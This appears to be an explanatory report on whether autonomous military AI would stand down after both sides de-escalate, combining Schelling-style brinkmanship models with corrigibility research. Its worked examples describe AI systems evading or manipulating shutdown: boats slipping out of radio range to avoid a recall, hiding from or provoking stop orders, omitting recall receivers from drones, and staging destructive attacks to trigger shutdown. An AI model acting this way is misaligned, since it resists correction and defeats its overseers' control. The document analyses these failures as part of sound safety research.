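# Guaranteeing that military AI stands down when both sides de-escalate

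## What it means for a military AI to stand down

Suppose that after a week-long naval standoff, the leaders of two states agree at noon to pull back, and both give the order. By evening the crewed ships on both sides are heading home, but one state's unmanned attack boats are still searching their patrol area, and after dark they sink one of the other state's frigates. The state that lost the frigate may have only minutes to work out whether its rival cheated or whether the boats kept attacking after the rival's leaders had ordered a withdrawal.

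A military AI has stood down when, on the order of its own state, it and everything it has set in motion have ended hostile action. The definition covers what the system has set in motion because a boat can stop firing while its missiles are still in the air, or while another machine carries out an instruction the boat passed on an hour earlier. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the danger in brinkmanship (pressuring a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster) normally falls when both sides retreat, but in this example the danger remains after both governments have retreated.

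### Which weapons are autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense has used nearly this definition since 2012. Its 2023 wording, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they don't need that person's approval to attack.

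At the UN in Geneva, a group of governmental experts has provisionally agreed on similar language. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of its targets beforehand. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the states in the talks agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026. A review conference in November extended the talks by two years but did not open negotiations on binding rules, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

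A weapon can meet these definitions without artificial intelligence. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it.

For a stand-down, whether a weapon is labeled autonomous matters less than what it does when nobody is in contact with it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that people mostly piloted by hand. If the data link failed, the drone could keep pursuing a target its operator had already selected. Such a weapon can continue its attack after a ceasefire begins, even though a human chose the target.

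### Three reasons for fighting on

Anyone trying to prevent the next sinking needs to know why the boats attacked, even though the reason makes no difference to the frigate's crew.

The boats may never have received the order, perhaps because the enemy jammed the link, a relay failed, or the boats were running silent to avoid detection. Some weapons are designed to work without a link. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone whose onboard software lets it operate where jamming has cut off radio control. States also have not agreed that they must keep a link open. In a United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks, Turkey's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgement should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

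Or the boats may have malfunctioned. FAS's *Weapons Autonomy* quotes the Pentagon's 2012 list of causes of failure, which includes human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the Patriot air defence system was involved in a couple of friendly-fire accidents in 2003.

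Machine learning also introduces brittleness, a sharp loss of performance in conditions unlike the training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. Both examples are hypothetical, but they are especially relevant to ceasefires, when ships turn around, escorts close up and aircraft go out to cover the withdrawal. A model trained on combat may have had very few examples of these movements.

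The remaining possibility is that the boats keep fighting because doing so serves their goal. This requires a goal-directed system, meaning one that chooses its actions to bring about an outcome and changes them when obstructed. A boat whose software compares possible courses and picks the one most likely to keep a strait empty is at least slightly goal-directed, while a mine is not. An order to stop can obstruct the outcome just as a reef can. Better radios and more testing should help with lost orders and malfunctions, but they may help much less here, because a more capable system is also better at finding a way around whatever blocks it. Ideally, the system would be corrigible, meaning that it would not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

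### How a system gets an aim that nobody intended

A system's "aim" here means only a pattern of behaviour, like that of a chess program that will give up its queen to reach checkmate and switch to another line if the opponent blocks the first. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or wants anything in the way a person does. A system can end up with an aim its owners did not choose, either through the objective they wrote down or through training.

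The written objective can favor staying over standing down even when the software works correctly. Suppose the navy wants the strait kept clear, and its engineers give the boats' planning software one point for every hour without an enemy ship in the strait. The mission lasts 48 hours, and the order to stand down comes after 12. If the boats go home and enemy ships then use the strait, the plan scores 12 points. If the boats stay and keep everyone out, it scores 48. Software that ranks plans by score will therefore rank staying first.

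The engineers might then subtract 100 points for disobeying any order that the boats receive. But a plan that takes the boats out of radio range just before hour 12 avoids the penalty, because the boats never receive the order, and it can still earn close to 48 points. Competent engineers would presumably catch this gap, but they might miss less obvious ones in objectives far more complicated than a count of hours.

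Scharre raises a related problem with instructions in ordinary language. Soldiers who are told that they may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war will usually interpret this vague instruction sensibly. He is not confident that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way, though he says they might.

Training can give a neural network an unintended aim even when nobody has written a bad objective. Engineers reward the network for good results in exercises and keep the internal settings that produced those results, rather than writing its aims line by line. If every exercise ended when the last target was destroyed, a network that had learned to fight until someone says stop would earn the same rewards as one that had learned to fight until nothing is left, and the engineers could not tell from the scores which rule their network had learned.

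Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a harmless version of this in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the far end. The agent still ran and jumped well but used those skills to pursue the wrong goal, whereas a brittle system loses its skills in new conditions. Because this is a toy result, nobody can use it to estimate how often a weapon would fail in this way.

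The Geneva experts' text of December 2025 has one relevant measure, which is that states should ensure a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would guard against a system's aim changing after launch, but not against an aim that was already wrong at launch.

### Four conditions of a stand-down

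A stand-down succeeds only if the order arrives, the system recognises it as genuine, the system obeys it in full, and the other side can tell that it obeyed. This report uses these four conditions to organise the evidence. They do not come from a treaty or military manual, and other divisions would also be reasonable.

Armies failed to stand down after a peace was agreed long before they had computers. British and American envoys signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but their armies fought at New Orleans two weeks later. News of the treaty had not yet crossed the Atlantic, so neither army had received an order to stand down.

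Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer in the Philippines, received leaflets saying that the Second World War was over, but he took them for enemy tricks. He held out until 1974, when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. His caution made sense, since an enemy would have reason to send a false order to stop (spoofing). Scharre describes a similar problem in nuclear command, the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work on an authorised order and never without one, but safeguards against an unauthorised launch can get in the way of an authorised one. Stricter checks on orders to stop make it harder for an enemy to switch a system off, but they may also lead the system to reject a real order.

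Fully obeying an order to stand down is harder than it sounds, because stopping new actions doesn't undo earlier ones. A navy can recall its minelayers in an afternoon, but the mines they have laid stay in place.

The other side may not be able to tell that a military AI has stood down. For example, armed drones might receive a genuine order to break off and then circle near the border while they wait for permission to land. To radar operators across the border, this would look the same as preparation for an attack.

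Existing rules deal mostly with a state's control over its own weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which the 2023 version replaced, called for clear procedures to deactivate a system's functions and for traceable feedback on its status, which helps trained operators. The *Rolling text* calls on states to ensure timely deactivation, or mechanisms for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, or both. None of its measures deals with how an adversary would know that the weapon had been disabled.

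All four conditions have to hold at once, so the stand-down is less reliable than any single condition. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the stand-down would succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The 95% is illustrative, and the conditions are probably not independent. For example, jamming that stops an order from arriving may also blind the sensors the other side would use to check compliance.

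### Narrow weapons and general agents

Most autonomous weapons in service do one job in one way. The Israeli Harpy, which Just Security dates to the early 1990s, finds enemy radar emitters and destroys them. It has no plan that its operators could obstruct, so if it attacked after a ceasefire, the cause would probably be a lost order or a fault. Ordinary engineering discipline can do much to prevent such failures, and the Pentagon's directive requires a good deal of it. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) described the directive's procedures as ensuring that weapons function as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow for termination.

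General AI agents, by contrast, take a task, break it into steps and carry out the steps with whatever tools they have. Many run on large language models. Armed forces want them for planning, cyber operations and command. Scale AI, an American contractor, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for agents of this kind. According to Just Security, it is unclear where they would fall among the Pentagon's categories.

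The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, includes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. In June the department announced a network of AI agents for commanders. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the passage on AI comes from a chapter about the future of targeting.

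It is an open question whether such an agent would in practice put its task above an order to stop, though the question hardly arises for a Harpy. It also arises for agents that only advise and never fire anything. They could keep a fight going if commanders acted on their reports that the enemy was still attacking.

The rules fit these agents worst because the Pentagon's definition covers weapons that select and engage targets, and a planning agent may do neither. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that cyber weapons were exempt from the directive's senior review before the 2023 revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June to issue an updated directive, which could narrow or widen the gap.

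### Ending a war at machine speed

Scharre asked in the 80,000 Hours interview, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" and said there are no good answers yet. Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had air and missile defences with automatic modes, because people are too slow to shoot down several incoming missiles at once. Scharre expects this kind of automated combat to expand, perhaps over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones react to each other along a whole front. Humans would then be something like coaches on the sideline, able to change the general guidance but not to step in at the moment of action. An order to stand down would be one such change.

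Scharre calls the danger a "flash war", after the flash crashes in which trading algorithms have sent markets plunging faster than anyone could react. Stock exchanges responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently. Scharre sees no good way to do the same in war. The reason seems to be that an exchange can halt all its traders at once because they trade through its machines, but nobody controls the machines of both armies.

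He thinks that militaries can choose how they use the technology, and that many officers want to keep humans in control. But he also quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions and made them faster.

Speed also makes it dangerous to stop first. Suppose both governments send the order to stand down at the same instant, but one side's swarm acts on it ten seconds before the other's. Ten seconds would hardly matter between human armies, but these machines react in milliseconds, so the side that stops first takes ten seconds of unanswered fire. A commander who foresees this has a reason to hold back the order until the other side has stopped.

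## Why danger normally falls when both sides retreat

A commander who waits for the other side to stop first still assumes that both sides will be safer once both have stopped. That is probably right in most crises between nuclear-armed states, and the theory of brinkmanship explains why. Thomas Schelling developed the theory around 1960 from a handful of historical cases and reasoning about incentives. It can show how a machine that fights on would change a crisis, but not how likely such a machine is.

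### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Suppose two states can each destroy the other even after being attacked first, and one tells the other to leave a disputed island or face nuclear war. The rival has good reason not to believe the threat, because carrying it out would be suicide. Saying only that it *might* launch is hardly more credible, because the rival can expect the threatening government to choose survival as long as it still has the choice.

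Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that a government can get round this by making threats whose outcome it does not fully control. A government that would never decide to start a suicidal war may still be willing to make one more likely, such as by putting its forces on alert or fighting a small war near the rival's border. A false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre could then start the larger war. He compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other may well row.

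His better-known image is of two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff, on a slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the drop. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can take a step down. Each step makes it more likely that one of them slips and drags the other along, though no one can say exactly how great the risk is at any point. The climber who cares less about the quarrel, or fears the fall more, should be the first to ask to go back up.

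The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual example. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) describes how Kennedy's naval quarantine pressured the Soviet Union by raising the possibility of shots at sea. During the crisis, a confused American U-2 pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems produced several false reports of missiles. In Pauly and McDermott's reading, Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk.

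For this kind of pressure, a small risk works better than a large one, because the danger begins as soon as the threatener acts and the rival needs time to comply. Schelling suggested a 1% chance of disaster for each week of defiance. If the rival took five weeks to withdraw, both sides would face a total risk of about 4.9%. At 50% a week, the disaster would probably kill both sides before the rival could withdraw.

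### The rival has to be able to end the danger

Schelling imagined the ideal instrument as a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if it lands on an unlucky number, the box sets off total war. Its owner shows the Russians that he cannot stop it and that it will keep running until they meet his demands.

The owner has given up control of the box, but the rival can still switch it off by complying. Without that feature the box would be useless as a means of pressure, because a rival who gave up the island would face the same spin the next morning and might as well have kept the island.

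Schelling made this a general rule in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The threatener must be able to stop or reverse the pressure when the enemy complies, "or else there is no inducement". He was writing about compellence, his term for making a rival do something, as opposed to deterrence, which is keeping a rival from starting something. A deterrent can be out of all proportion to what it protects, since a minefield that nobody enters never goes off. Compellence usually has to start hurting before the rival acts, so both sides have to live with it for a while and both need it to end.

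Both kinds of threat also need an assurance. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" only works if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. In deterrence, each quiet day helps confirm the assurance, but in compellence it is harder to demonstrate in advance. A state that retreats a mile wants to know that its rival won't then demand a second mile, but it may have only the rival's promise to rely on.

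A weapon that nobody can recall might therefore deter a rival before a crisis but discourage it from retreating during one. If a navy announced that its unmanned boats would attack anything in a strait and could not be called back, the rival might stay out. But once both sides had ships there, the same boats would take away much of the rival's reason to leave, because the navy could not guarantee that they wouldn't attack, even if it sincerely wanted peace.

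Schelling did consider forces that a government can't control. He wrote that an enemy's aggression might have too much momentum to stop, or that the enemy might be acting through puppets or satellites beyond its immediate control. He advised threatening such an enemy with a modest risk of war instead of certain war. If the enemy can't stop, a state that threatened a one-in-twenty risk still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. This is sensible advice for dealing with an enemy that may be unable to comply, but it doesn't cover the case where the enemy complies and its weapons keep fighting.

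He also did not claim that retreat always brings the danger to zero. In one of his examples, a European country sends a nuclear-armed missile over the Soviet Union every day until Soviet troops leave Hungary. The sooner they left, he wrote, the sooner the risk from that cause would be "terminated or reduced". For the pressure to work, leaving only has to be clearly safer than staying, so the size of the reduction matters a great deal.

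### How much risk a state will accept

The political scientist Robert Powell modeled the climbers' situation mathematically in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988). He treated a crisis as bargaining by turns between two states, each unsure of the other's resolve. In the basic form of such a model, a state can use its turn to concede or to raise the risk of disaster further. If it raises the risk and disaster doesn't follow, the turn passes to its rival. The game ends when one state concedes or disaster happens.

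Resolve here has an exact meaning. It is the highest chance of disaster that a state would accept rather than concede. Let *w* be the value to the state of winning, *s* the value of submitting and *d* the value of disaster. The state is indifferent between submitting and gambling on victory when the chance of disaster equals

(*w* − *s*) / (*w* − *d*).

If a state values winning at 10, submitting at 0 and disaster at −90, the limit on the risk of disaster it will accept is 10/100, or 10%. If it values winning at 30 instead, the limit rises to 25%. If both states knew both limits, the less resolved one would have little reason to begin, since it would expect to lose. But each knows only its own limit, so each may take one more step in the hope that the rival is about to give in.

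The military balance plays almost no part in this. Powell (2015) reintroduced it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* by assuming a trade-off between power and risk. A challenger that uses more force may do better on the battlefield but also makes the confrontation more dangerous. One result is that a challenger uses less force when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender.

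The clearest treatment of time is in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025), which gives a conventional war between nuclear powers two hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. One rate, *n*, is for accidental or inadvertent nuclear war, and Schram expects it to be higher where states have automated or decentralised their launch decisions. The other is for an ordinary military ending and equals α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α is a scaling constant. This makes lopsided wars short and evenly matched ones long. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates.

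Suppose *n* is 0.02 a day and α is 0.02. An even war (*p* = 0.5) then lasts ten days on average and has a 20% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the war lasts about four days, and the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to about 8% because there is less time for one to start. Schram uses this logic to explain why states sometimes act more forcefully under nuclear risk, as the Soviet Union did when it crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956.

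These models all assume that the danger ends when the crisis does. Once a side has conceded or won, it receives its payoff, and no later disaster can take that away. This is a reasonable simplification for crews who go home when ordered to, but it would be a bad one for weapons that keep fighting. Winning quickly would then improve safety less than Schram's model implies.

### When the danger outlasts the crisis

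The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the daily chance of disaster during a crisis, let alone the chance that a machine would cause one afterwards.

Suppose a crisis lasts ten days, with a 2% chance of disaster each day, and the danger ends when both sides retreat. The chance of getting through all ten days is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the total chance of disaster is 18.3%.

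Now suppose both governments retreat on the tenth day, but one side's machines keep creating a 0.5% daily chance of disaster for another 90 days. If the two states have survived the crisis, the chance of disaster over those 90 days is 36.3% (1 − 0.995⁹⁰). The daily danger is a quarter of what it was during the crisis but lasts nine times as long, so the aftermath is about twice as dangerous as the crisis.

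If the daily chance of an accident halves every day after both sides retreat (1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on), the total chance of an accident from then on is only about 2%.

| After a ten-day crisis at 2% a day | Chance of disaster in the aftermath | Chance over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ends at once | 0% | 18.3% |
| Accident risk halves each day | 2.0% | 19.9% |
| Machines add 0.5% a day for 90 days | 36.3% | 48.0% |

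The machines also reduce what each side gains by retreating. Retreating used to remove all 2 points of the next day's danger, but with the machines active it removes only 1.5, because half a point remains whatever the governments do.

Take the earlier values of 10 for winning, 0 for submitting and −90 for disaster, and consider a government deciding whether to hold out for one more day. If retreat ends the danger, holding out adds an expected loss of about 1.8 (2% of 90), so the government should do it only if it sees at least an 18% chance that the rival will give in tomorrow. If the machines keep running after a retreat, holding out adds an expected loss of only 1.35 (1.5% of 90), and the threshold drops to about 14%. A government that puts the chance at 16% would concede in the first case and hold out in the second. The rival faces the same choice, so both are likely to hold out longer,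 with a 2% risk of disaster each day.

This result assumes that the machines run until a fixed date, for example because they carry fuel for 100 days, so that every day of crisis replaces a day of lower danger. If instead the 90 days begin only when somebody retreats, and come whether a side wins or loses, waiting doesn't use up any of them. The chance of disaster is just as high, but the reason to concede today instead of tomorrow is about as strong as before. Which assumption fits would depend on the weapon.

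In the limiting case, the machines would keep the danger at the full 2%, as the black box would without its off switch. Conceding would then remove none of the danger, so neither government would have a safety reason to concede.

The prospect of this danger might keep states out of crises in the first place, since a government that expects a 48% chance of disaster has a much stronger reason to stay out than one that expects 18%. But this only works if the government knows about the machines beforehand. If it discovers only on day eight that the boats may not come back, it will have entered the crisis without that stronger reason to stay out, and will then have less reason to retreat.

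### Accidents and aims after a retreat

Accident risk usually falls when both sides retreat because the situations that cause accidents become rarer. Suppose rival ships and aircraft have 20 close encounters a day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, for a total risk of about 2% a day. If the forces move apart and encounters drop to five a day, the risk falls to about 0.5%, and once all forces are back at base it is close to zero. Lowering alert levels has a similar effect, because crews at lower readiness have more time to check a warning and less reason to believe it.

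The danger takes time to fall, though. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba on 28 October 1962, but American strategic bombers stayed at heightened alert until the middle of November. Withdrawal can also produce accidents, because both sides are watching for a trick. Expecting the danger to halve every day is probably too optimistic for many real crises. Still, because accidents are unintended, nobody tries harder to cause them when the two sides separate.

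A goal-directed system might become more dangerous when both sides retreat. For example, software controlling a fleet's boats might earn points for keeping a strait empty. While the fleet is present, its crewed ships do much to keep the enemy out. When they go home, the software has to keep the strait empty with fewer ships, and its best remaining plan may be to attack earlier and farther out. The enemy's retreat can also favor an attack, because departing ships with fewer escorts are easier to hit and sinking them prevents their return.

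Retreat could also make such a system harmless by satisfying its aim. If the boats aim to keep the strait empty, they have no reason to fire once the enemy leaves, at least until the peace terms let the enemy's ships back in. But a withdrawal would not satisfy the aim of destroying the enemy's fleet, because the fleet still exists after it has gone home. Planners who must give a weapon an aim would do better to choose one that a withdrawal fulfils, although this doesn't help if training has produced some other aim.

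The constant 0.5% in the example is therefore a crude approximation. A goal-directed system's danger could be near zero for weeks and then jump when a convoy enters the strait. It could also rise higher than it was during the crisis, which would make retreating more dangerous than staying on guard.

Quiet days are weak evidence of safety. Schelling remarked that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe. If the risk of disaster is 0.5% a day while the machines are active, two states have an 86% chance of getting through 30 days without disaster. A rival who initially saw a 50% chance that the machines were active would still put it at about 46% after 30 quiet days.

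### Autonomous weapons as a way of committing

Brinkmanship gives a government a reason to deploy weapons that it might be unable to stop. In a footnote on the black box, Schelling observed that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is, because the enemy then has less to gain from testing the owner's nerve. Autonomous weapons could serve the same purpose in a crisis, because the rival knows that a leader who has already handed over the decision to fire can't lose his nerve at the last moment.

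In a 2018 article on autonomous weapons in international crises, Nathan Leys considered how such weapons could lead to escalation that leaders had not chosen. The loss of control that makes a state's threat believable also makes this escalation possible, so the state can't easily keep the believable threat without the risk.

One version of the tactic would respect the rule about compliance. The owner could not restrain the weapons while the rival stayed, but they would stop reliably once the rival left. The black box works this way and is easy to imagine, but a real weapon would have to recognise compliance for itself, from sensor data, in a contested sea. If it relied on its owner to report compliance, the owner could send the report at any time, and the rival would know that the owner could still stop the weapon.

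Governments also have more ordinary reasons to deploy autonomous weapons, such as jamming and the speed of incoming missiles. A navy might buy autonomous boats for those reasons and find out only in a crisis that they also weaken its rival's incentive to retreat.

### If a human keeps the final choice

Pauly and McDermott think that Schelling's theory leaves out the people who make the decisions. They argue that leaders can't control every incident but still choose how to respond, and that without a "preexisting doomsday machine" somebody has to decide to use nuclear weapons. In their account, the element of chance comes from human psychology. Leaders may overreact to accidents, lose control of their emotions when humiliated or provoked, or misread the intentions behind something their rival's subordinates did.

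Pauly and McDermott's argument is partly a criticism of Powell. They say his earlier work held that nothing is left to chance if escalation stays under rational control. They reply that leaders who keep control are not always rational, and that a rival who knows this has reason to be afraid.

If they are right, a machine that fights on is less directly dangerous than the worked example suggests, because it can sink a frigate but can't decide to start a nuclear war. (The Soviet Union's Perimeter system comes close to the doomsday machines they make an exception for.) The daily 0.5% would then be the product of two chances, such as a 1% daily chance that the machines attack after the retreat and a 50% chance that a leader whose ship has just been sunk responds in a way that ends in disaster. If the 50% fell to 10% because the leader could see that the attack was unauthorised, the daily danger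 would be 0.1%, and the 90-day total would drop from 36.3% to 8.6%.

The objection is a good one, but it shifts the problem more than it removes it. An attack after a ceasefire seems very likely to provoke the reactions that Pauly and McDermott describe. It looks like treachery, humiliates a leader who has just made a concession, and can lead him to see intent where there was none. Their account also gives a strong reason to care whether the other side can tell what happened. If it can, a government may be able to calm its rival even before it can stop its own boats.

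### If secure states have no need of dangerous AI

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2026 that states confident in their second strike (their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) have less reason to integrate AI into their forces in dangerous ways. A government that knows its submarines will survive can wait for a human to check a warning, so it may be less tempted to automate its response than one that fears losing its ability to retaliate in the first half hour.

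This seems right for nuclear command, and it suggests that the risk is most worrying in states with small or vulnerable arsenals. There is some survey evidence on the separate question of whether automated nuclear threats would impress a rival.

But the boats in the strait are conventional weapons, and a secure nuclear deterrent does little to reduce the appeal of a drone that works under jamming. It may even increase that appeal if leaders feel safe enough to take risks below the nuclear level. A conventional war can also weaken the confidence that Horowitz relies on. Schram notes that states in a long war may unintentionally undermine a second strike by attacking each other's communications and command systems. If an autonomous weapon did this after a ceasefire, a state that had felt secure at the start of the crisis could feel insecure just when its rival expected it to relax.

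### If war remains a political decision

Some scholars doubt that great powers stumble into war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work comes up in RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, pointed out how much American strategic thought rests on the idea that statesmen can "lose control" of events. Schelling's theory is a leading example. Trachtenberg thinks that in July 1914, the classic case, the leaders understood fairly well what they were doing. On this view, the use of nuclear weapons will remain a political decision, and leaders who don't want a nuclear war will find ways to avoid one.

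Schelling had a partial answer to this. He thought a government's decision in a crisis was itself somewhat unpredictable, because it could depend on who happened to be in the room, which studies the staff had finished, and what an officer with delegated authority did before anyone could consult the president. Even a wholly political choice can therefore be impossible to forecast a week ahead.

Nuclear-armed states have had few severe crises, and none has ended in nuclear war. That record is too short to show whether the risk in each crisis is small or almost zero, but it gives some reason to think that 2% a day is too high, at least for an ordinary crisis.

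Retreat would still leave this problem if the daily risks were much lower, however. If every daily figure in the worked example is divided by ten, the crisis carries a 0.2% chance of disaster a day and the machines 0.05%. The ten days of crisis then carry a 2.0% chance of disaster and the 90 days afterwards a 4.4% chance. The aftermath is still about twice as dangerous as the crisis, and conceding still removes only three-quarters of the daily danger. If leaders really do keep nuclear weapons under firm political control, an attack by the boats is more likely to restart a conventional war that both governments had agreed to end than to cause a nuclear one.

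## What theory says about machines that accept shutdown

Researchers have mostly used theorems and small models of idealised agents to study whether a capable machine can pursue a goal well and still stop when ordered. A theorem can show that a design would fail even if its software worked perfectly, or that it would succeed under stated assumptions, but it can't show whether a real weapon meets those assumptions. In this literature, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably acts to bring that outcome about.

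### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation helps with almost any objective, so a machine may protect itself even if nobody programmed it to value survival. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, said that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The boats that scored 48 points for staying in the strait and 12 for going home had a similar incentive to avoid being recalled, and they would have had it even if they earned their points by mapping the seabed.

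Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what a better design would have to do. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button, which can stand for any order to stop. The agent should:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- do nothing to prevent the press
- do nothing to cause the press
- build subordinates and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands
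- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The shutdown problem is to meet all of these requirements at once. A boat that did nothing would never resist an order, but it would be useless to a navy.

Engineers might try subtracting points for disobedience, as in the earlier example where the boats slipped out of radio range to avoid the penalty. Soares and colleagues think this approach is generally unsatisfactory, because the agent still gains by finding behaviour that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a related weakness in the usual ways of training language models on human or AI ratings. These methods combine every norm into a single learned score, which doesn't guarantee that obeying the off switch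 will outweigh finishing the task.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument from self-preservation proves less than it seems to. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals as a whole. An agent that also gives weight to its owners' wishes could lose more by defying them than it gains by staying on. Thorstad is discussing catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, which would frustrate most goals. His objection is less reassuring here, because sinking a frigate after a ceasefire wouldn't frustrate the goal of an empty strait. But he is right that much depends on what else the builders put into the objective.

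Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made a more formal argument in 2023 about situations that an agent never met in training, which for many weapons would include a ceasefire. They assumed that training leaves the rewards in such situations entirely open, so every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely to be the one the agent learned. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, swapping the rewards of two states turns each reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. The more ways the agent has to stay on, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

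Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because modern systems generalize from their training to new cases. He says a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is probably right for large models trained on varied data, but a boat's network trained only on combat exercises that never included an order to stop would have much less to generalize from.

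### Paying the machine for what it loses by stopping

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever enough AI could take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the guard acts, so that it has no reason to interfere.

A hypothetical example shows why the reward for stopping has to be exact. A boat expects to score 48 points if its mission runs to the end, and there is a 50% chance that an order to go home will arrive first. The boat can give up 2 points to hide from radio contact, which cuts that chance to 10%, or give up 2 points to behave so alarmingly that the chance rises to 90%.

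| Points for going home when ordered | Does neither | Hides from the order | Provokes the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 42.6 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 74 | 51.4 | 94.6 |
| Whatever the plan would have earned without an order | 48 | 46 | 46 |

If the reward for being recalled is too low, the boat scores best by hiding, and if the reward is too high, it scores best by provoking a recall. Only the matched reward makes it best to do neither.

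Soares and colleagues wrote this as a formula. Let *U*ₙ be the agent's score on its normal goal and *U*ₛ its score for shutting down properly. If no order comes, the agent receives *U*ₙ. If an order comes, it receives *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where *a* is what the agent did beforehand and

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no order, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | order, *a*].

E stands for the expected value. The correction *f* makes the shutdown score equal to what the agent would have expected to score if nobody had interrupted it. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when it sees the button pressed, and that it won't give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely.

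They also proved that it won't give up anything to make sure its subordinates can stop. Suppose the boat is about to release ten attack drones, and fitting them with receivers for stop orders would lower its score by one point. If the drones can't be recalled, the boat's expected score for a proper shutdown falls, but *f* rises to make up the whole loss. The boat therefore scores one point higher by leaving out the receivers, however much damage the drones might do after a ceasefire. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but agents built on it act as though they held false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

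The compensated agent can also gain by arranging to be interrupted when things go badly. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it can expect to earn 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the agent's button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Under the formula, a plan is worth what the agent earns when the button is unpressed, so this plan is worth 10. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive actions after every setback, so that its operators press the button for it. In a fleet at war, that could mean indiscriminate attacks whenever a battle was going badly.

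### A robot that treats the order as information

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design in which the machine gains by keeping its off switch working. Their robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off. If the human stops exactly those actions that would do harm, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or harm.

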